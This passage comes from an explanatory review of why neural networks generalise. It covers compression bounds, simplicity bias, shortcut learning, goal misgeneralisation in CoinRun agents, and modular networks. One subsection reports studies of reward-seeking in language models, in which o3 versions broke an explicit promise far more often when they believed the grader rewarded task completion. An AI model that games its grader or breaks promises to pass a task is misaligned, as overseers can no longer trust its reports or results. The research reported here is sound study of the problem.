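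The bounds also change with the data. On ordinary photographs, a convolutional network compressed better than a plain one with the same number of weights, and so had a better bound. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the pixels of the photographs, the convolutional network compressed worse than the plain one. When they shuffled the labels, so that there was nothing to learn, the bound rose to 100% for both.

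Later papers applied the method to language models. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the first useful bounds of this kind, for models with over 800 million weights, and the bounds improved as the models grew. These bounds treat each document as one independent example, and there are too few documents for a tight bound unless the model is severely compressed. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) reports that models compressed this way wrote ungrammatical text. That paper instead counts each token, a word or piece of a word, as a data point. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the same number of bits allows a gap about 32 times smaller, because the gap shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of examples. With less severe compression, the bounds extend to models with 70 billion weights.

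### What the bounds leave unexplained

A bound can be valid without capturing why a network generalises. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, examined the two parts of Lotfi's bound, the compressed network's training error and a penalty that depends mainly on its description length. As the data grew, the training error rose towards the test error instead of staying near zero. The description length stayed almost constant for both digits and photographs, so it did not reflect how learning changes with more data.

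The size of the ImageNet network supports the same conclusion. At 46.3 kilobytes, it would have a gap of about 32 percentage points by the simple formula in the previous section, so a bound of around 94% implies that the compressed network misclassified more than half of its own training images. The bound covers this compressed network, not the same design trained in the usual way. Zhang and Louis point out that modern networks often reach a training error close to zero. Lotfi's method gives up some fit to get a shorter description, which is regularisation, but the puzzle was why networks generalise without it.

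Zhang and Louis found other measures even less reliable. One of them, the path norm, adds up products of weights along the routes from input to output, and a low value is supposed to indicate a simple network. When they cut the learning rate (the size of the training steps) by a factor of ten in one experiment, the path norm rose from about 0.1 to at least 100,000 while the test error barely changed. In many modern networks, the weights can also grow without changing any prediction. Such measures depend on the weights, and many different weight settings can produce the same function, so they are a poor guide to how simple the function is.

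A bound based on random weights did better. Let P(S) be the probability that a network with random weights gets all m training labels right. Mingard and colleagues give the approximate relation

true error ≲ −ln P(S) / m

If a network produced every possible labelling of 10,000 yes-or-no examples equally often, P(S) would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ and the bound on error would be 69%, which is useless. If P(S) is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the bound is 10%. Zhang and Louis calculated this bound for two-class versions of datasets of digits, clothing and photographs. The bound ranked the datasets correctly by difficulty, tracked the fall in error as the amount of data grew, and rose steadily as more labels were corrupted.

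This supports Mingard and colleagues' explanation, with some limits. Zhang and Louis computed P(S) by treating the network as infinitely wide, which leaves out feature learning and any effect of the training method. The bound also applies to a network drawn at random from those that fit the training data, which may differ from the one that training produces.

### From simple classes to simple models

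Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the way these accounts use Occam's razor. Classical learning theory proves that a class with low capacity has a small generalisation gap, whatever the source of the data. The newer accounts define simplicity as a property of an individual model, such as a low norm or a short description, and assume that simple models generalise. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects any such property to generalisation in the way that capacity does. Calling this assumption Occam's razor therefore makes a substantial claim about the data look like a general principle of method.

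Lotfi's bound looks like a counterexample, because it applies to a single model and becomes tighter as the description becomes shorter. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the prior does the work. The theorem behind it, which Wilson states in general form, is

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where P(h) is the weight that the prior gives to the model h. It holds for any prior chosen before seeing the data. Length enters only when someone sets P(h) to roughly 2 to the power of minus the model's length. A prior that favoured long descriptions would have an equally valid bound, and that bound would be tight if a model with a long description happened to fit. Lotfi's bounds are tight because the models that fit photographs are short in the code that Lotfi and colleagues chose. They attribute this to the "tremendous amount of structure" in real data, and Sterkenburg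 and colleagues point out that this is exactly the kind of assumption that needs support.

### Is the world simple, or only our data?

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to support the assumption. The most ambitious is to claim that the world is simple. E. K. Chen proposes as a basic principle of reasoning that simpler statements are more likely to be laws of nature. Mingard and colleagues come close to this view when they suggest that the success of networks in science reveals something deep about the structure of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that the success of machine learning might be evidence that the world is simple, but simplicity inferred from that success cannot then explain it. The experiments of Goldblum and colleagues have this weakness, because the labels they found simple were ones that networks had already learned to predict. Simple laws of physics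 would also be little evidence about whether the label "cat" is a simple function of pixels.

A more modest idea is that people make data simple when they choose categories, take measurements and put the results in a standard form. Lotfi's experiment with shuffled pixels shows that the form matters. Shuffling every photograph in the same way loses no information, because the shuffle can be undone, but it removed the convolutional network's advantage. That advantage therefore depended on how cameras and file formats lay out an image. Curation cannot be the full explanation, though. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that language models learn very well from internet text, which is hardly a constructed data set.

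The remaining option is to claim only that the assumption holds in particular fields. Robert Batterman and James Woodward, for example, argue that photographs have special statistical regularities, such as similar patterns at different scales, and that deep networks are well suited to finding them. Teney and colleagues find that the usual bias towards simple functions is close to ideal for classifying images but not for some other tasks, including learning from tabular data.

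The experiments fit this local version best. Mingard and colleagues found that the bias helped with simple targets and gave little advantage with very complex ones, so its value depends on the problem. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables into images, and their results suggest that the bias helps in many fields. But a network can predict a table fairly well without the best bias for it, so their result is compatible with Teney's. This version is less general, because someone has to check the assumption in each new field.

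### The best reply

Wilson's strongest reply is that his theorem does not assume a simple world. If the data are complicated, no short model will fit them and the bound will be loose, as it was for shuffled labels. If a short model does fit, the bound is tight and the model will probably predict well. Structural risk minimisation works the same way, and Sterkenburg and colleagues accept it as a sound use of Occam's razor. They remark that Wilson's theorem is essentially a case of it in which each model is its own class. The distinction between simple classes and simple models is therefore less sharp than their objection suggests.

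This reply would require Wilson to credit the guarantee to a prior fixed in advance, not to shortness itself. The guarantee is also of little use for networks that memorise many wrong labels, as the previous section explained.

Mingard and colleagues have a different reply, which does not depend on a theorem about short descriptions. They changed the strength of the bias while keeping the network's layout and the task the same, and the errors on simple targets changed with it, which is direct evidence that the bias causes good generalisation on those targets. Their bound does not need a definition of simplicity, because P(S) measures only how readily a network with random weights produces the labels that people want to predict. They could drop the name "Occam's razor" and keep the explanation, but they would still have to explain why random networks produce the labels of photographs so much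 more readily than most other labels, which requires facts about photographs.

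## When does a preference for simple rules fail on new inputs?

A preference for simple rules fails when an easily learned feature predicts the right answer in the training data but not on new inputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a network that was meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays but learned to recognise which hospital had taken each one. If one hospital treats far more pneumonia patients than another, that rule scores well on X-rays from both but is useless at a third.

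Predicting from the hospital is a *shortcut*, an easier rule than the one the designers intended. Both rules fit the training data, and the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Held-out X-rays from the same hospitals would not expose the problem, because the shortcut works on them too.

In this section, simplicity mostly means the simplicity of the function a model computes. The experiments measure it by the shape of the boundary between classes, by how quickly the output varies with the input, or by how fast a network learns the function.

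### Ignoring 249 useful features

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built artificial data in which they knew how simple each feature was. Each input has 50 numerical features. The first lies between 0.1 and 1 for "yes" examples and between −1 and −0.1 for "no" examples, so a single cut at zero separates them. For each of the other 49, the "yes" and "no" examples occupy five alternating bands, so separating them takes four cuts. Any one feature is enough to predict every label correctly.

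To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling all 49 banded features at once did not change the predictions, but shuffling the single simple feature reduced accuracy to chance. The result was the same with 249 banded features and one simple one. When the simple feature was removed, networks learned the banded ones perfectly from the same number of examples, so the original networks had enough capacity and data to learn them.

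A version with images gave the same result. Each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph, either a 0 above a car or a 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs. If a new image had a 0 above a truck or a 1 above a car, these networks would get the vehicle wrong.

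Shah and colleagues also proved that the effect occurs in networks with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the problem. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later gave a more general definition of a feature and showed that the effect occurs in these networks under that definition.

The preference can raise error even when new inputs come from the same source as the training data. In another experiment, the simple feature gave no information about the label for 10% of examples, so a rule based on it could be right at most 95% of the time. The other features, now with seven bands each, still predicted every label. The networks scored between 94% and 95% on new data, regardless of their size or how the researchers tuned the training. They got at least 98% of the training examples right, so they must have fitted many of that 10% individually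 instead of learning a banded feature that would have predicted them all.

*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports a related harm in data with no obvious shortcut and equal numbers of examples from each group. It attributes the harm to one group's patterns being more complex for the model than another's.

These cases are extreme by design. In real photographs, features overlap and few predict the label perfectly, so Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their results have wider relevance.

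### Small changes that flip a prediction

A model that relies on one feature is also easy to fool. An *adversarial* change is a small alteration to an input, chosen to make the model give the wrong answer. Suppose a model takes an equal vote of 50 features, each the same distance from the point where its vote would switch. To cancel the vote, an attacker has to move all 50 by that distance. Measured as a straight-line distance, this change is √50 (about seven) times the change needed to fool a model that uses only one of the features.

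Shah and colleagues looked for a single small change that would flip a network's predictions when added to any input. In the first data set, 99.6% of the change they found fell on the simple feature. In the images, 99.3% of it fell on the digit rather than the photograph. Networks of three different designs had essentially the same weak point in the artificial data, which may explain why an attack built for one network often works on another.

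Two common remedies, combining several networks and *adversarial training* (training on inputs already altered to fool the model), made the networks somewhat more robust, but the resulting models still ignored every complex feature. Voting helps decision trees because they make different mistakes, whereas these networks all overlooked the same information.

### How much data does it take to outgrow a shortcut?

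Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that a network selects features as if it were minimising the length of a two-part code. The part that describes the rule has a fixed length, while the part that records the labels grows with the amount of data.

Suppose the mango shopper's usual stallholder puts a sticker on most of the good mangoes. The rule "good if it has a sticker" costs 20 bits and is wrong about 10% of mangoes. The intended rule, based on the fruit itself, costs 500 bits and is wrong about 1%. If a rule errs on a share q of cases, recording the labels takes

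−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits per example. That is 0.47 bits for the sticker rule and 0.08 for the fruit rule, a saving of 0.39 bits. The fruit rule costs 480 bits more to describe, so it gives the shorter total code after 480/0.39, or about 1,240 examples.

With fewer examples, the sticker rule scores better by this measure. With more examples, it loses that advantage because it keeps making mistakes, and each one adds bits to its total. The third rule in the table memorises which of this stallholder's crate codes mark good fruit. It takes 5,000 bits to state but is wrong about only 0.1% of mangoes at this stall.

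| Examples | Sticker rule (bits) | Fruit rule (bits) | Crate rule (bits) | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67 | 508 | 5,001 | Sticker |
| 1,000 | 489 | 581 | 5,011 | Sticker |
| 10,000 | 4,710 | 1,308 | 5,114 | Fruit |
| 100,000 | 46,920 | 8,579 | 6,141 | Crate |

The fruit rule gives the shortest code only between about 1,240 and 65,000 examples. Beyond that, the crate rule's greater accuracy saves more bits than its extra length adds, so the shopper ends up with a rule that fails at any other stall. Marty and colleagues call this range a robustness window. Limiting the data can therefore protect against a complex spurious cue, because the learner sees too few examples for the cue to shorten the code. If the crate rule took less than about 585 bits to describe, the window would disappear, and the fruit rule would never give the shortest code, however many examples the shopper saw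 at this stall.

More of the same data doesn't help if the shortcut never fails in training. If every good mango at the stall has a sticker and no bad one does, the sticker rule needs 20 bits however many mangoes the shopper tastes, and the fruit rule always needs at least 500. The shopper has to taste different mangoes, such as ones from stalls that use stickers differently. If the sticker rule fails on 2% of the combined examples, the fruit rule needs fewer bits after about 7,900 examples. If it fails on 30%, about 600 are enough.

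Earlier experience can also change the threshold. Marty and colleagues suggest that a network already trained on varied data needs fewer extra bits to describe a complex rule. If this reduced the bits needed for the fruit rule from 500 to 100, that rule would overtake the sticker rule after about 200 examples.

The same arithmetic may explain why Shah's networks kept using a feature that was right only 95% of the time. Leaving 10% of labels to chance adds 0.1 bits per example to the description of the data. If a perfect rule takes 5,000 more bits to describe, it gives a shorter total description only when there are more than 50,000 examples.

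### Testing the compression account

Marty and colleagues tested their account on images of handwritten digits, which a network had to sort into those below 5 and the rest. The images came from two environments. In the first, low digits were green and high digits were red, and in the second the colours were reversed.

In one experiment, three-quarters of the images came from the first environment, so colour alone predicted the label 75% of the time. The digit's shape predicted it perfectly. Networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on shape when trained on more, as in the sticker example.

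In the other experiment, the two environments were equally common, so colour alone did not predict the label. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, which limited shape to 85% accuracy, and based each image's colour on the resulting label. Each image had a watermark in a column of pixels at its edge, drawn from 50 patterns for each environment. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could tell which environment an image came from and then read the label off the colour without error. With a moderate amount of data, the networks relied on shape. With more, they switched to the watermarks, which would be useless in a new environment.

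Marty and colleagues then varied the noise in each feature and the number of watermarks. Their theory's predictions of the data size at which the networks would switch had a correlation of 0.976 with the observed sizes. More watermarks delayed the switch, as the theory predicts.

The account predicts the networks' choices well, but its measure of simplicity depends on the networks themselves. Like Yang and colleagues, Marty and colleagues used excess bits to estimate description length. They did this by training the same kind of network on one feature with the others shuffled. A feature is simple by this measure if a network learns it quickly. The experiments therefore show that how quickly a network learns each feature alone predicts which one it will choose when they compete, but not why it learns colours faster than shapes.

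The experiments also used small networks and features that were easy to separate. Even in this simple setting, the networks shifted gradually from one feature to another.

The upper end of the window is hard to use in practice. As the learner passes it, the error on held-out data from the same source keeps falling, because the crate rule is more accurate at that stall. A designer who watches only this error will keep adding data. The designer needs examples from another source to notice the change.

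### Where the preference comes from

The random-weight experiments of Mingard and colleagues suggested that much of the preference for simple functions comes from a network's design. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) identified which parts of the design matter. One is the *activation function*, which sets how a unit responds to its weighted inputs. The most common one, ReLU, blocks negative signals.

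Researchers drew random weights for many neural network designs and measured the complexity of the resulting functions in three ways, including how rapidly the output rises and falls as the input changes. Networks with ReLU activations produced simple functions regardless of depth or weight size. With S-shaped, bell-shaped or wave-shaped activation functions, complexity rose sharply as depth or weight size increased.

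Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, also biased networks towards simple functions. Multiplying signals together, as the attention layers of language models do, biased them towards complex functions. Adding more units to each layer had no effect on the bias, which fits poorly with Wilson's suggestion that larger networks are more strongly biased towards simple functions, though his evidence came from trained networks.

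Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference between slowly and rapidly varying functions. Gradient descent could train it, but it predicted new inputs too badly to be useful in practice. Removing the preference entirely is therefore no improvement, and the remaining question is how strong it should be for a given task.

One experiment used lists of whole numbers from 0 to 15. Each list's label depended on the remainder when its sum was divided by 10, 7 or 4. As the sum grows, the label alternates between "yes" and "no", faster for smaller divisors. ReLU networks could fit the training data perfectly in all three cases but generalised only with the divisor 10. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three once the researchers had tuned the scale of the signals, and the best scale was larger when the label alternated faster. Others failed at every scale, so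 matching the overall complexity of the target is not enough.

The same adjustment changed which feature a network used. Images showed a digit beside a coloured band, and both the digit and the strength of the colour matched the number the network had to predict. Networks with a strong preference for simple functions used the colour. Networks with an intermediate preference read the digit best, and those with a preference for very complex functions read it less well.

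### Tasks that suit a different bias

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues used a program to design the activation function for each task. The program represented the function as a curve defined by about 50 points, trained a network with it, tested the network on held-out examples and adjusted the curve to improve the result.

For classifying images of digits, clothing and common objects, the program barely improved on ReLU. When it started from ReLU, it found a slightly smoother version that many designers already use. The 2025 paper suggests this is because researchers chose today's components largely by trying them on image tasks.

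When the network had to predict the digit's value as a number instead of choosing a class, the learned curves were more irregular, the functions more complex and the predictions clearly better. On 16 tables of real data, ordinary networks generally did worse than boosted trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. In such tables, a small change in a column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly, and smooth functions fit these jumps poorly. The best level of complexity varied between tables, and ReLU networks already did well on some of them.

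The largest differences came from arithmetic with remainders. Networks often fit such data long before they predict new cases well, a delay called *grokking*. With a learned activation function, a network trained on addition with remainders converged about ten times faster. A single function trained on 22 arithmetic tasks at once averaged 61.5% accuracy across them, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. Some of the networks with learned functions later began to overfit, which the ReLU networks did not do once they had generalised.

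These results support the view that the right bias depends on the problem, but they come from simple networks, and the program had held-out examples to guide it. That guidance matters most for shortcuts. On images that combined a digit with a photograph, a ReLU network used only the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. A learned activation function shifted the network towards the photograph. Finding that function required validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label, so the researchers already had to know what the shortcut was. Even then, the networks mostly returned to the digits with enough training.

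### The agent that ignored the coin

Shortcuts also appear in *reinforcement learning*, in which a learner, called an agent, learns from rewards for its actions instead of from labelled examples. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents usually ignored it and ran to the end.

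The agents still dodged obstacles competently, so they had kept their skills but used them for the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The reward was what the designers wanted, but in training, reaching the coin and going right always earned the same reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn a substitute goal when it depends on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback than the intended goal.

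The agent's score can make the problem hard to see. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels got a randomly placed coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava on its way to the right.

It is also hard to tell which goal an agent has learned. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with one component that chose actions and another that estimated expected reward. The second component's estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agents walked through it in all 114 cases. The first component had learned to keep moving right, the second had learned to predict high reward near the wall, and neither had learned the goal of reaching the coin.

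Varied training largely corrected the mistake. When 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. This fits the compression account, in which a shortcut loses its advantage once it sometimes fails. But the amount of variety needed differs between tasks. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese in the top-right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over a fairly large region before the agent stopped heading for the corner.

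A designer can also make better use of the rare levels that separate the two goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) selects training levels by *regret*, the difference between the best possible score and the agent's score. An agent that follows a shortcut has high regret on the levels where the shortcut fails, so the method chooses those levels more often. In a cheese maze where only 1% of levels separated the goals, the agent learned the wrong goal under ordinary training and the right goal under this method. The method still needs a few such levels to start with.

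### Which strategy does training favour?

Recent work on language models asks what happens when several strategies earn the same reward. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how behaviours spread during reinforcement learning with a formula borrowed from population genetics. In each batch of training, the weight of a behaviour (on a logarithmic scale) grows by

c · π · A

where c is a constant of the training method, π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, and A is how much better than average those attempts score. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 30% of its attempts and uses the intended method in 3%, both always succeed and the rest fail. A is the same for both, but the shortcut's weight grows ten times as fast, so its lead widens although the reward does not distinguish them. In this formula, how common a behaviour is at the start has the role that description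 length has in the compression account.

Across the 318 training runs in the report, starting frequency and reward together predicted the outcome better than starting frequency alone. Some behaviours became far more or less common during training.

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied the strategy of working out what the *grader* (the automated process that scores the answers) rewards and supplying it, which could earn as much reward as the intended behaviour in almost every task. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed.

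The test was a programming task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the grader's criterion had a larger effect later in training.

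This result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a blog post by vigji, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

If the effect is real, more varied training may not remove it. Adding levels where the coin isn't at the right-hand end exposes an agent that only runs to the right. But a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants will score well on the new tasks too, so the extra data won't penalise this shortcut.

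Variety in training may even strengthen reward-seeking. In a mathematical toy model, *Physics of RL* finds that sufficiently diverse training makes reward-seeking dominant even when it starts out very rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so researchers can test arguments like this one quantitatively. Højmark and colleagues also expect further reinforcement learning to favour pleasing the grader, because it is a general strategy that scores well in many environments. Looking for the coin is also a general strategy, so whether variety helps depends on which general strategy the model learns.

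## When does a modular model need less data?

A modular model needs less data when the task splits into sub-problems that hardly interact and the model's parts match those sub-problems. The experiments with learned activation functions showed that the best inductive bias depends on the task, and modularity is a bias that suits tasks that split this way. If the parts don't match the task, restricting the model to those parts adds error that more data can't remove.

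### Modules in the task, the design and the trained network

A *module* is a part of a model that has its own parameters, handles one sub-problem and interacts little with the other parts. A task, a design or a trained network can each be modular without the others being modular.

A task is modular if separate calculations on separate information lead to the correct answer. You can read a three-digit number, for example, by identifying each digit separately. A design is modular if the designer leaves out connections between its parts before training. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) uses the standard definition for trained networks, in which units form clusters with many connections inside them and few between them. Even if a designer builds four modules, each may do part of every calculation after training.

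### What a modular model rules out

Suppose 12 switches control a lamp, and a learner has to predict from their positions whether the lamp is on. The switches have 2¹² = 4,096 possible settings. If the lamp can follow any rule, the learner needs a table with 4,096 entries, and after seeing 4,000 different settings it can only guess about the other 96.

Now suppose the switches sit in four boxes of three. Each box's own switches alone determine whether it flips the lamp, and the lamp is on when an odd number of boxes flip it. The learner needs a table of eight entries for each box, or 32 in total. It can start with every switch off, then try the seven other positions of each box while the other boxes stay off. These 29 trials are enough to predict the lamp for all 4,096 settings. For any setting, the learner counts the boxes whose positions changed the lamp when tried alone. The lamp differs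 from its all-off state exactly when that count is odd.

The bound for finite classes gives a comparison for examples that arrive at random. The table sets both tolerances at 5%.

| What the learner assumes | Table entries | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule is possible | 4,096 | 56,843 |
| Four known boxes, known way of combining them | 32 | 462 |
| Four boxes of three, but unknown which switches share a box | 32 | 655 |
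| Four known boxes, unknown way of combining them | 48 | 726 |

The first figure is far larger than the number of possible settings, so the bound is useless in that case. The second is based on 2²⁹ rules instead of 2³², because reversing every entry in any two of the tables leaves the lamp unchanged. The last row adds a table of 16 entries, one for each combination of the four boxes' outputs.

The saving holds even for large models. Each box's table could be a neural network with a million weights, and the four networks together could still compute only 2²⁹ different rules. The rule "on if at least three switches are on" is short to state, but no model of this kind can compute it, because the effect of one box depends on how many switches are on in the others. The simplicity is in the model class, which has low capacity because its design excludes most interactions between inputs.

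### When the groups are wrong

Suppose switches 3 and 4 share a circuit that flips the lamp only when both are on, but the learner has put them in different boxes. For every setting of the other ten switches, the model is wrong on at least one of the four settings of this pair, so its true error is at least 25%, however much data it has. If the learner has also separated another such pair, say switches 6 and 7, the minimum rises to 37.5%.

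The learner can at least detect the mistake, because with 100 random examples and one separated pair, the chance that any setting of the tables fits all the examples is under 0.02%.

A learner that doesn't know the groups needs only about 190 extra examples (third row of the earlier table), because there are just 15,400 ways to divide 12 switches into four boxes of three. Computing time is the harder problem, because there are about nine trillion ways to divide 24 switches into eight boxes of three.

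The groups need to capture the interactions that often affect the answer, but missing a rare one does little harm. If the lamp also flipped whenever all 12 switches were on, the best four-box model would be wrong on one of the 4,096 settings.

### How data needs grow with the number of inputs

When the inputs are numbers instead of switches, the learner can't list every setting and has to assume that the function is smooth. Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann (2026), in *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction*, summarise the classical result, which Charles Stone proved in 1982. For n examples with d inputs, the best achievable squared error shrinks in proportion to

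n^(−2β/(2β + d))

where β measures how smooth the function is. In 2020 Johannes Schmidt-Hieber proved a similar rate for functions built up from smaller functions. If the pieces are smooth enough and each takes at most t inputs, t takes the place of d, apart from slowly growing factors.

With β = 2, cutting the error tenfold takes 1,000 times as much data for an ordinary function of eight inputs, and 100,000 times as much for one of 16. If the function is built from two-input pieces, it takes about 32 times as much data in both cases. This guarantee assumes that the learner finds a network that fits the data almost as well as any network of a suitable kind can, but it doesn't show that gradient descent will find one.

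Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, reach a similar conclusion by treating a network as a weighted sum of random features, fitted with the smallest possible norm. They assume that a function of d inputs has about

Ω^(2d)

free parameters, where Ω is a constant. On an artificial task, the value that fitted best was 1.57. Each extra input then multiplies the number of free parameters by about 2.5, and ten extra inputs multiply it by about 8,300. The data that an ordinary network needs therefore grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

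Their modular network adds up the outputs of several smaller networks. Each takes only b numbers as input, and each number is a weighted sum of the original inputs. If b stays small while d grows, the exponential term depends on b rather than d. The result assumes that the target has the same modular form, that the module outputs are added together, and that the network's output is linear in its parameters.

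Boopathy and colleagues conclude that the number of examples a modular network needs does not depend on d, which is slightly too strong. Their proof requires more than d × b parameters, because the learner must also work out which weighted sums each module should receive, and the claim applies only when there are more training outputs than parameters. So with one output per example, the number of examples must grow at least in proportion to d. Proportional growth is still much slower than exponential growth.

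### A modular design that did worse

Boopathy and colleagues tested the theory on a sum of functions, each made of sine waves along its own random direction in the input space. The task had two to nine inputs and an equal number of modules. For each kind of network, they searched for the number of examples needed to reach a set test error.

Modular networks that started from random weights needed more examples than ordinary ones, even though their design matched the task. Gradient descent often failed to find the directions, which the theory treats as easy to find.

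Their remedy is to choose each module's starting direction before ordinary training. Suppose the output depends only on the first input. A curve fitted against the second input would have to jump between examples that are close on that input but far apart on the first, and such a curve takes large weights. The method therefore adjusts each direction until the data can be fitted with smaller weights. With this start, the modular networks needed the fewest examples and did nearly as well as networks that began with the true directions.

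A second version of the task replaced each direction with the distance from a fixed point. It had five inputs, five modules and 1,000 training examples. A third task, Compositional CIFAR-10, joined several photographs into one input and asked for the class of each. The table gives the results for inputs of six photographs, where random guessing would get 10% right.

| Network | Error on the distance task | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on new class combinations |
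|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.302 | 42.9% | 42.6% |
| Modular, random start | 0.555 | 45.7% | 45.3% |
| Modular, chosen start | 0.393 | 50.5% | 49.9% |

For the last column, no combination of six classes appeared in both training and testing. This lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point for every network, including the ordinary one, so the new combinations added little difficulty. The modular networks did better because they recognised the individual photographs better. Part of that gain probably came from all 32 modules using the same weights, which let them learn what a cat looks like from examples in all six positions. An ordinary network has to learn this separately for each position.

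The chosen start also lost its advantage over the random one when the researchers added heavy noise to the training images, with both at about 34.7%. Boopathy and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, their networks still needed more data as the number of inputs grew, which they attribute to the difficulty of training modular networks on many inputs.

### How exact must the match be?

*On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) gives the strictest answer. Its simplest example has eight objects, one for each combination of two sizes, two shapes and two colours. An agent receives an object's three features and its position in a row. It must produce some turns that depend only on the features, and a memorised routine that is different for every object.

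A learner that uses position to choose the turns has to see all eight objects, while one that uses only the features needs three. If each feature is +1 or −1, the objects form four pairs of opposites. In a linear model an object's opposite adds no information, so any three objects from different pairs are enough. Three objects drawn at random come from different pairs 57% of the time, and four random objects include three from different pairs 91% of the time. The advantage grows quickly with the number of features: ten features describe 1,024 objects, but the feature-based learner needs only ten well-chosen examples.

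Jarvis and colleagues studied networks that compute only linear functions, because they could then calculate the whole course of gradient descent. For every data set in their family, an ordinary network learned to use position as well as the features when choosing the turns. When the turns and the routines had separate modules, the module for turns still relied on position if it received position as an input. That module learned the general rule only when its sole input was the three features and its sole output was the turns.

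Their test counts any reliance on position as failure, although a slight reliance might hardly change the predictions, as with the lamp that flips when all 12 switches are on. The result therefore proves that an imperfect split leaves some contamination, but doesn't measure how much error that causes.

Another experiment used images of three handwritten digits side by side. The network had to predict each digit separately and also classify the whole number as one of 1,000 labels. In an ordinary network, the error on the digits could not reach its minimum until the error on the whole number had also fallen, and the digit predictions generalised poorly to new images. A network with two separate streams, each with half as many filters, reached a test error near zero on the digits. Both streams received the whole image, so separating the outputs was enough for good generalisation on the digits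 in this case.

Jarvis and colleagues describe how the problem could arise in photographs. If many of the red things in the training images are Ferraris with a visible logo, a module meant to detect red may learn to detect the logo instead. This shortcut will make the module unreliable when another part of the model uses it to find a red ball.

### New regions of the input space

Modules that match the task can also help under distribution shift. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained networks on a bell-shaped surface over two inputs. They trained only on points where the two inputs have the same sign and tested on points where the signs differ.

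One experiment compared an ordinary network with one that processes each input in its own module and then combines the modules' outputs. The modular network was usually about as accurate in quadrants left out of training as in the training quadrants, while the ordinary network was much worse there. Each module had been trained on both positive and negative values of its own input, so only the combinations were new. The modular network also did better when the training and test regions were random patches and the pieces of the function were sine waves.

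The modular design rules out most wrong answers in the unseen quadrants, but about two or three of every 20 modular networks still found a different function that fits the training quadrants. One simple version squares each input but keeps its sign, adds the results, and computes the height from the total, ignoring its sign. At (0.5, 0.5) it gives the correct height, 0.37. At (0.5, −0.5) the signed squares cancel and it gives 1, although the correct height is still 0.37.

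### Modules that evolve

Biological networks are often modular, and researchers have simulated several ways this could evolve. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed that modules evolve when goals keep changing but share the same sub-problems. For example, a network might first have to detect whether an image has objects on both sides, and later whether it has one on either side. In their simulations, networks evolved modules under such goals and adapted faster, while networks with a fixed goal did not become modular.

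*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) later described a mathematical model in which such goals also speed up evolution. However, *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that the effect appears only when goals change at certain rates, that it can fail with other types of network, and that it is unclear how many natural environments change in this way.

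Clune and colleagues tested a simpler cause of modularity, a penalty on connections, which works with a fixed goal. Nerve fibres take material and energy to build and run, so evolution should favour networks with fewer and shorter ones. They evolved networks to detect from eight pixels whether there was an object on both the left and the right. Selection rewarded correct answers in all populations, and in half of them it also favoured a smaller sum of squared connection lengths.

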